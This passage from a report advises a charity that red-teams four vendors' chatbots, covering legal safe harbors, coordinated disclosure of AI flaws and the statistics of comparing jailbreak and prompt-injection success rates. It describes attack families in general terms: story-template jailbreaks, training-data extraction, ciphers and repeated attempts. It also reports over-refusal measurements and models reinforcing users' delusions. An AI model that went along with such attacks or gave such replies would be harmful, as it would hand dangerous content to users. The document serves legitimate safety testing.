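Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and contains no public-interest defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. If the defence covers only security vulnerabilities, it will leave the same gap as the US policy.

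EU law is more helpful on contracts. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise certain kinds of hacking. Its recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation, say that breaking a user policy or terms of service shouldn't be the only basis for criminal proceedings. In an EU country, the charity's strongest argument would be that it used its own account and broke only the provider's terms, though this wouldn't prevent a civil claim.

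Some member states go further. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for security vulnerabilities without permission, provided that they report what they find and do no more than necessary. They also need the national cybersecurity authority's agreement before publishing. That condition may be reasonable for a vulnerability in a hospital's network, but it would not suit a comparison of chatbots.

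### Liability for what the model produces

Some material is illegal to create or possess, whatever the reason. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, particularly with image and video generators. A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect a tester from prosecution, so outside testers should leave child sexual abuse material out of their tests.

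In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. This is better than a general exemption for researchers, because the state would know in advance who was creating the material and how they would store it.

Text can also be illegal to possess. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Act recognises journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses but doesn't mention charities. The list isn't exhaustive, so a charity could argue that its work also qualifies, but it would be safer to avoid asking models for such information or to partner with a university.

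### The two promises proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises, one about lawsuits and the other about accounts.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms for that research only. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

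Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended and offer a transparent appeal. It would also run an access programme with independent and timely review, and could not limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems listed in the policy. They would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

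Several developers already had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. The proposal would cover any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and dangerous instructions. It would also stop a company from making the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision at the time, so researchers couldn't rely on their protection, which the company could withdraw after seeing the results.

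After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the scope ambiguous. But in October 2025, OpenAI removed the research exception from its usage policy.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne runs bug bounties and vulnerability reporting for other companies. On 20 January 2026 it launched a standard safe harbor for AI research, which its customers can choose to adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants a limited exemption from its restrictive terms, and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. This closely follows the legal promise proposed in 2024.

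The framework covers research on unintended outputs and ways around safety measures, as well as security. HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the company and the tester disagree, they should look to accepted standards and best practice. The company can't withdraw protection retroactively.

HackerOne's AI safe harbor applies only if a company opts in, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default for new programmes. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, and opting in doesn't add any systems to the list that researchers may test.

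HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any AI developer that had adopted the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Both run their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which takes some of them only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and a comparison between four vendors doesn't fit that definition well.

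### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter, so that chapter covers all four of the charity's vendors.

The signatories agreed to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their models after release, and to publish criteria for choosing them. They also promised no "legal retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication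 but not block it indefinitely.

This is the strongest commitment that any of the large AI companies has published, because it protects publication as well as testing. But it appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access to, so a charity that buys an ordinary account probably can't rely on it. To be protected, the charity would have to apply to the company it wants to test.

| Protection | Legal action | Account suspension | Main limit |
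|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | No federal CFAA charges for security research | Not covered | Companies and states can still act |
| Copyright Office decision (2024) | Jailbreak prompts probably fall outside section 1201 | Not covered | Doesn't affect contract or CFAA claims |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues (2024) | Developer promises not to sue | Developer promises appeals and reinstatement | Developers have to adopt it |
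| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No legal retaliation by companies that signed | No explicit promise | Probably covers only evaluators the company has accepted |
| HackerOne framework (2026) | Company promises not to sue and waives some terms | No explicit promise | Covers only systems that the company lists |

Governments could make such promises compulsory. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided the work follows established best practices. They also wanted to avoid a "liability gap", where someone suffers harm and nobody has to pay for it. That is sensible, since a tester who carelessly publishes a working attack shouldn't escape responsibility by calling it research.

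### Would attackers pose as researchers?

Companies worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor should depend on what people do rather than who they say they are. A tester facing a legal claim would have to show afterwards that the work had followed the rules. Someone who used a chatbot's advice to forge prescriptions could not show this and would get no protection.

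This reply works well for lawsuits. The company gives up only its right to sue people who turn out to have followed the rules. Criminals have little to gain from the promise, since they already risk prison and are unlikely to worry about a contract claim.

It works less well for accounts, because a provider has to decide whether to block a request before it knows what the user will do with the answer. If it lets a dangerous reply through, it can't take the reply back after finding that the user acted in bad faith. So a provider shouldn't switch off its filters just because a user claims to be a researcher.

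But a tester like the charity doesn't need that, because it is testing the product with its filters on. It needs a quick and fair way to recover its account after a suspension. An attacker who abused the appeals process would have to identify himself and explain his requests to a reviewer, and would get back only an ordinary account.

A determined attacker might still fool the reviewer, for example by reporting a minor flaw and hiding a serious one. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable API keys. The approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse. This would make impersonation harder, but it would also make approvers cautious, and a university might hesitate to vouch for a newspaper or a small charity. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies could also leave organisations that criticise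 them off the list of partners.

Appeals therefore suit uninvited testers better than advance approval, as long as the appeals are fast. If an appeal took three months, the provider might retire the model before the charity got its account back.

### What remains unprotected

The charity would have good arguments in a US court if a provider sued over its fictional-framing test, but it has no comparable protection against losing its accounts. No existing protection guarantees that uninvited testers will get their accounts back, and people who test for harms other than security flaws have the least official support.

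Promises from one company also don't bind others. The charity would need separate assurances from each vendor, from any cloud service in between, and from the owner of any real website an agent might visit. Under HackerOne's framework, a company has to support a researcher sued by a third party, but it can't make the third party drop the case.

When the charity asks each vendor for permission, it should therefore also ask for a written promise not to sue over the agreed test and to restore the account promptly if an automated system suspends it. A vendor that agrees to the test but won't promise to restore the account can still stop the test halfway through.

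## Who should be told before publication, and what should be withheld?

The charity should tell all four vendors its findings on the same day and let each respond before it publishes. It should publish its failure rates and scoring method, but not the story template or most of the harmful replies. Software security has long-standing customs for handling dangerous findings, though only some suit AI.

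### How software security handles a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the provider first, and the two agree when to make it public. This is a compromise between publishing at once and telling only the provider. Criminals can use a newly published flaw in a web browser, for example, before the company fixes it, but a company can leave a flaw open for years if nobody else is told.

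The finder sends a private report that names the affected version and explains how to reproduce the problem. The vendor confirms it and releases a patch. The details then become public, often under a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. If several vendors share the flaw, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them.

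Security researchers customarily give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish this limit, and normally publishes when it expires even if the vendor has no patch. CERT/CC usually allows 45 days. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing flaws that the company finds in other companies' software. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently, or attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

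### A case from 2023

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities found that an unusual kind of request made ChatGPT depart from its normal style and reproduce passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They followed the 90-day custom before publishing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | The researchers find the flaw |
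| 30 August 2023 | They report it to OpenAI |
| 28 November 2023 | They publish, 90 days after the report |

Carlini started out as a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). That background may help explain why the team kept so closely to the software timetable.

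The custom worked fairly well here because one company ran the product and could block the particular request. But the researchers pointed out that blocking it wouldn't remove the memorised text from the model, so somebody might find another way to get it out.

### Why AI flaws fit the custom badly

A jailbreak can rarely be fixed completely, whereas a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and check that the vulnerability is gone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. More training or a stricter filter may cut an attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, perhaps while making the model refuse more harmless requests. After 90 days, the vendor may therefore have made real progress but still have no patch to announce.

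The same attack may also work on several vendors' models, particularly if they have similar designs or training data. If the charity told one vendor first, that vendor could announce a fix that showed attackers how to break the other three models. It would also have a head start in the comparison. Telling all four vendors on the same day avoids both problems, but leaves out the many companies that build products on their models.

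The charity's main finding is also an average failure rate rather than a single bug. Suppose one vendor's product gives harmful replies to 80 of the 400 requests in the story template, or 20%. If the charity sends the vendor those 80 requests, the vendor could block only those and leave the weakness in place. Withholding some of the 80 wouldn't help much, because the vendor can probably find them in its logs once it knows which account the charity used.

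The charity therefore needs requests that it has never sent. It could write 500 at the start, set 100 aside at random, and use them only after the vendor reports a fix. If the product then fails on 2% of the old requests but 18% of the new ones, the vendor has probably blocked the examples and little else. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio similarly keeps some tasks private and gives companies only summary scores on the others, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

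People have to agree on what a product should do before anyone can report a failure rate as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The organisers of a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference tried this approach by giving testers a document that set out the model's intent and scope, asking for statistically valid reports, and having an independent panel settle disputes. A vendor that has never said how often its product may fail can dismiss almost any failure rate as normal.

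### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt the customs for reporting software flaws to general-purpose AI. It proposes a standard flaw report, rules for testers, company programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws, and better ways to pass reports to everyone affected.

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what the standard report should contain:

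- the system in which the tester found the flaw
- the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is
- for harmful outputs, statistics on how often they appear in response to relevant prompts

The last item makes the form suitable for the charity, which has a rate to report. If a red-teamer sends a single shocking transcript, the company can't tell whether the failure happens every time or once in ten thousand tries.

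Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises the rules of engagement, which are much like the conditions of the 2024 safe harbor proposal. Testers who followed these rules would get similar protection.

The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would take a single report from a tester and forward it to the affected developers, the companies that host the model, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set the date of public disclosure and handle requests for more time, so a small charity wouldn't have to judge whether a large company needs another month. But the center would be a tempting target for thieves, because it would store many attacks that still work.

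### What exists now

The closest thing to the proposed system is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting site released as a demo on 1 July 2026. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw, from security holes to harmful advice. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site turns their answers into a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the report without leaving a copy on the site's server, then choose who should get it.

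Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly at launch. The charity could use the site to write its four reports, but it should also send each one itself and ask for confirmation. The makers estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. They haven't yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

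One of the site's connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate reports of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review each report and, if they think it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. These services cover much of what was proposed for a coordination centre in 2025. However, CERT/CC's form is designed for vulnerabilities, so it would suit a report about a prompt that makes an agent leak passwords, but might not suit a finding that a model gives distressed teenagers bad advice 5% of the time.

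The US government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has a similar limit. It brings together findings about software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs to essential infrastructure, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*.

### Where the companies take reports

AI companies have good channels for security bugs and poor ones for harmful model behaviour. Longpre and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026, including four that belonged to three of the charity's vendors.

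| Channel | What it accepts | Route to public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Security vulnerabilities | Yes |
| OpenAI's "Report content" form | Harmful or rule-breaking content | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Security vulnerabilities, including some prompt attacks | Yes |

Google sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels. Anthropic has also run an invitation-only bounty for attacks on its models' safeguards. The survey didn't include SpaceXAI.

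In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Most accepted reports about unauthorised access to data or theft of a model, but many excluded jailbreaks and false statements by a model.

A security researcher can therefore expect a specialist to read the report, and may receive a reward. The charity may have to use a form meant for ordinary users complaining about a single bad reply. It should submit the form to prove that it gave notice, and also write to a named person on the company's safety or policy staff.

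Testers should be cautious about sending their study through a security channel. OpenAI accepts encrypted reports of security incidents but tells senders that the information "must be shared unconditionally", which probably means that they can't limit what OpenAI does with it. The phrase doesn't clearly require senders to keep quiet, but testers who want to agree a publication date should do so in separate correspondence.

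Bounties can impose much stricter confidentiality. OpenAI's general bug bounty, launched in 2023, required researchers to keep details confidential until the company authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Its 2025 bounty for attacks on its biology safeguards went further, requiring participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all their prompts, the model's replies, their findings and their communications with OpenAI.

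Those terms make sense for a search for universal jailbreaks in biology, where a leaked finding could be dangerous. They would ruin the charity's study, because signing them could bar it from publishing any of that vendor's results in the comparison. Anybody who plans to publish should read a bounty's confidentiality rules before applying, and keep bounty work separate from the study.

Child sexual abuse material needs separate treatment, because attaching it as evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI has a question about it in the first step and directs the reporter to the proper authorities without accepting the material. Of the 12 existing systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database's form gave any guidance on it.

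### Notice, right of reply and approval

Companies and testers often talk about "sharing findings in advance" without settling what the company may do with them.

| Arrangement | What the company receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | Reduce the flaw or ask for more time |
| Right of reply | The findings about its own product | Correct errors and comment |
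| Redaction right | The draft report | Remove agreed kinds of sensitive information |
| Approval | The draft report | Block publication, or stall it by not answering |

The charity should notify its vendors before publication so that they can protect users, and should give them a chance to respond because its findings might be wrong. A company could show, for example, that the charity's script had mistaken an empty reply for a refusal. The charity doesn't need anyone's approval to publish.

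Invited testers often accept the company's right to approve what they publish. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, research based on the tester's work must be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing". OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published after going through it. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

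The contracts also define confidential information broadly, to include the tester's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt exempts results from publicly released models if they appear in non-commercial research, but the approval clause has no such exemption. OpenAI presents the excerpts as illustrations, so a particular tester's contract may handle this differently.

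OpenAI has a better argument for controlling what invited testers publish than it would have for controlling what the charity publishes, because invited testers see unreleased models and company secrets that the charity, like any other customer, doesn't see. The charity's position is much like OpenAI's when OpenAI finds a flaw in software it uses, and in those cases OpenAI keeps the right to publish without the vendor's consent.

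The evaluators' own standards are stricter than the contract. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers that Transluce founded and chairs, issued a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions as sufficient access, enough time and computing power, transparent methods, and evaluator control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

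For evaluators embedded in a company, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for "full editorial control" and rules out any payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators don't have full editorial control if the company has an unlimited right of approval, even if it uses that right generously.

A narrow right to redact can be compatible with independent testing, as in Apollo's terms with OpenAI. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, similarly lets companies redact confidential business information but not unfavourable results. GovAI recommends almost the same terms for embedded evaluators.

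Good contract terms don't remove all pressure on evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop companies from using future access as leverage. The point about access is the hardest to answer, because hoping to test next year's unreleased model can influence an evaluator in the same way as hoping for more free credits. Testers who buy their own access face much less of this pressure.

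### Full openness or withholding

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends transparency by default, with good reason. Readers can't interpret a failure rate without knowing the method behind it, and other researchers can't find mistakes in material they never see. Souly and colleagues were able to run a celebrated jailbreak themselves, which is how they discovered that it mostly produced nonsense.

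Publicity also puts pressure on companies. Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that people currently either email flaws to a developer and hear nothing more about them, or post them on social media to shame the company. Neither approach ensures that the company fixes the flaw. Citing earlier research, Longpre and colleagues (2026) report that outside disclosure has greatly sped up software patches.

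Software researchers can usually publish an attack after users have had a chance to install a patch, but a jailbreak may have no dependable fix. A published prompt could therefore remain useful to criminals for as long as the product is on sale, and might work on other products too. The Canadian institute warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". It also thinks the risk of test prompts ending up in training data falls substantially only if a large proportion of the test set is withheld.

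These are reasons to withhold working prompts and dangerous replies, but not the rates, the number of attempts, the model settings or the judge's instructions, none of which helps a criminal much. If testers withhold those details too, readers have to take the result on trust.

If the prompts are withheld, a vendor can call them unfair and readers can't check whether that's true. Giving the full files to vetted researchers largely solves this, as long as the vendors don't do the vetting. The charity should choose the recipients itself, include at least one with no ties to any of the vendors, and publish its criteria. A government safety institute would be a sensible recipient for the most dangerous material.

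### Deciding what to release

The charity can put each item through five questions, in this order:

1. **Could it be illegal to possess or share?** If so, the charity takes legal advice and contacts the proper authority. It doesn't attach the item to an ordinary report.
2. **Does it contain dangerous instructions or personal data?** If so, the public gets a description or a redacted version.
3. **Would it help a reader to get harmful replies from a product now on sale?** If so, only the affected vendors and vetted researchers get it.
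4. **Would publication spoil a later test?** If so, the charity keeps a random part private.
5. **Does none of these apply?** Then the charity publishes it.

The answers lead to different treatment for different parts of the study.

| Material | Public | Vetted researchers | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and over-refusal rates, with counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Categories of request and the family of attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
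| Example exchanges | A few, redacted | Yes | From their own product |
| The 400 harmful requests | Only those already public | Yes | Those that failed on their product |
| The story template | No | Yes, under written conditions | Yes |
| Harmful replies | No | A sample, to check the judge | From their own product |
| The 100 unsent requests | No | No | No |

When the charity redacts an example, it should remove both the wording that makes the attack work and the harmful details in the answer. Deleting a chemical's name is not enough. The charity should mark each cut and can describe what it removed, for example as "four steps, two of them specific enough to follow".

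Even a table of rates can help an attacker. If it shows that one chatbot answers 60% of requests about forged prescriptions and the other three answer 5%, a forger knows which one to use. Customers and regulators need that information too, so the charity should normally publish it. It could delay the figure for that category until the vendor has had time to respond.

The waiting period should depend on what publication would reveal. Two weeks is probably enough for overall rates, because the company only needs to check the facts and write a reply. Ninety days is a reasonable limit for the template, and the date should be the same for every vendor. If the product is giving self-harm instructions to teenagers now, the charity should tell the company that day and publish a general warning within days, since parents can act on it before the company does.

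When the 90 days end, a software researcher would usually publish the attack whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The charity can put similar pressure on a slow vendor without releasing the template, by rerunning the test with the 100 unsent requests and publishing the new failure rate beside the old one.

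## When does a gap between two scores show a gap between two models?

A gap between two attack success rates shows that one product resists attacks better only if the tester used the same definition of harm, the same requests, the same number of attempts and a judge that makes the same errors on both products. The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce, which a confidence interval can show. Even then, the comparison can mislead if the product with the lower rate refuses many harmless requests, or if its few harmful replies are more severe than the other product's.

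### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and their Microsoft colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons don't support their conclusions. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a particular kind of attacker, with particular resources, gets a particular kind of harmful reply. They say comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and if each rate measures its probability accurately ("measurement validity").

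They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one. These figures don't show that the new treatment works better, however many patients took part, because they cover different lengths of time.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in a well-known study of Llama 2. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for an established one. The 89% came from collecting 392 replies to each request, picking the most harmful-looking one and counting a success if it was harmful. The 31% came from a single reply to each request. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

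When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings. Most of the apparent advantage came from the number of replies. They also sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B with no attack. At a very high temperature, 83% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply in 50 tries. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

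Many of those 160 requests were poor measures of safety anyway. They were meant to break providers' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Gaps between categories are even harder to interpret. If a test suite has easy questions about adult content and hard ones about hate speech, a model will seem weak on one subject only because of how the questions were written.

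A judge can also create a gap between two equally safe models. Suppose both models give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. On model A it catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so it reports a harmful reply rate of 46%. On model B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. The charity therefore has to check its judge separately for each vendor.

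### How repeated attempts inflate a score

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2% and 50 attempts, that chance is about 64%. Two identical products would therefore score 2% and 64% if the tester made one attempt per request on the first and 50 on the second.

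Careless quotation can have the same effect. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for a prompt injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt against Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Sol's 15-attempt rate is ten times Opus 5's, but comparing it with Opus 5's single-attempt rate would make it look a hundred times higher.

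Real scores usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The difference is probably because some test items are much easier to break than others. Once the easy ones are broken, further attempts mostly go to items that rarely break.

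The formula still works for each request separately. If request *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, the overall score after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over all the requests. The ranking of two products can therefore reverse as the number of attempts rises. Suppose that each of the charity's 400 requests has a 2% chance of breaking product A on each attempt, while 20 of them always break product B and the other 380 never do.

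| What counts as a failed request | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful reply on a single attempt | 2% | 5% |
| At least one harmful reply in 5 attempts | 10% | 5% |
| At least one harmful reply in 50 attempts | 64% | 5% |
| A harmful reply on all 5 attempts | Almost 0% | 5% |

Product A is safer than product B against somebody who asks once and gives up, but less safe against somebody who keeps trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it works on every attempt, which measures how reliably the attack works. This rule favours product A, because almost nothing works on A five times in a row.

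Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a reversal like this between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. An attack that randomly changed letters did worse on the first attempt than one that added specially trained text, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the letter-changing attack had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the other.

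Few outsiders can make 1,000 attempts per request, so Feng and colleagues estimated the result from 100. They assumed that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and fitted it to the data. Their estimates missed the real score by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate straight into the formula gave an average error of 12.0 points. The simpler method assigns a probability of zero to any request that never succeeded in 100 attempts, even if its true chance is one in 300. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of attack, product, judge and set of requests, so the charity would have to fit a new one for each vendor.

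The attempts also have to differ from one another. If one vendor's API returns the same refusal word for word 50 times while another's gives 50 different replies, the tester has hardly made 50 separate attempts on the first product. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting, for each request, the number of distinct replies divided by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means that almost every attempt produced a different reply.

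### Equal budgets and equal attacks

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures the attack budget in calls to the model under attack, because every attack needs such calls and an outsider can count them. It allows up to 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests. Its results for two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, depend heavily on the family of attack.

| Family of attack | Success on Llama 3.1 8B | Success on GPT-4o |
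|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the text | 96.0% | 54.5% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Ciphers | 84.5% | 96.0% |

Testers would call GPT-4o much safer if they used only random changes, but less safe if they used only ciphers. The cipher attack used at most five calls per request because it has five fixed templates. The charity's single story template can show which product best resists that kind of fiction, but it can't support a general ranking.

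Scores for attacks that unfold over a conversation can also depend on the attacker's budget, because a larger budget lets the attacker explore more routes through the conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared such attacks with generous and restricted budgets and found that some depended heavily on the budget while others hardly changed. For those that depended heavily on it, the score partly measures how much searching the tester allowed.

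An ordinary success rate is also the same whether a safeguard fails on the first call or the hundredth. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit to successes that take more steps. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI scores products by the estimated cost of breaking them reliably. Cost is a better measure of deterrence than a percentage, but it is only an upper estimate, since a more skilled attacker might find a cheaper method.

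Tuning an attack on one product biases the comparison against that product. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks on a public red-teaming platform also worked on other models. Suppose the charity revised its template until it worked on every request to vendor A, then sent the same text to vendor B. If half of the attacks also worked on B, the attack success rate would be 100% for A and 50% for B, although B might have done just as badly against a template tuned on B.

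The charity can avoid this by developing the template on a model outside the comparison. Or it can make the same number of tuning calls to each vendor's model, though each model will then receive different text. The second method tests how well each product withstands an equal amount of effort, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

### Differences in the product around the model

Companies' own figures can look comparable when they describe different tests. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's prompt injection result of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's 31.5% for one of its models. OpenAI's figure is a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on one type of product. Anthropic's is an attack success rate across 129 browser environments, against an attacker that adapted to the model. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1, which gives 3.7%, would not make the two figures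 comparable.

Settings can change the result for a single model just as much. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

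**API or consumer app.** For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half through the ChatGPT website. A simulated user voiced delusions or conspiracy theories, and research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed slightly more on the website. Testing only the API would have overstated how much ChatGPT improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

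No standard correction can turn an API score into an app score, because even the direction of the difference varied. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the behaviour of one API endpoint reversed within two months, so testing vendors at different times adds another source of error.

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told four frontier models about an injury after a conflict, 30 times in each setting. In text apps and through the API, the models always told the user to get medical care, but all four did so less often in voice apps. In the API tests, no model ever asked whether the user was safe. The study used only one scenario, but it gives a charity concerned with people in distress reason to test the apps as well as the API.

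Comparing one vendor's bare API with another's finished app would favour the app for reasons unrelated to the model, because developers who build on a model usually add their own instructions. In a 2025 test of several models, *SAGE* reports an average failure rate of 11.0% in a plain setup and 3.6% for the same models in a finance application, possibly because the finance instructions kept them on topic. Anthropic also reported that safety instructions in its consumer app's system prompt improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harm.

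**Provider filters.** *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with questions about protein design. Anthropic's models refused 2,223 times, and 99.8% of those refusals cited safety policy as the reason. The researchers think this uniformity reflects Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, so they don't attribute the refusals to the models' training alone.

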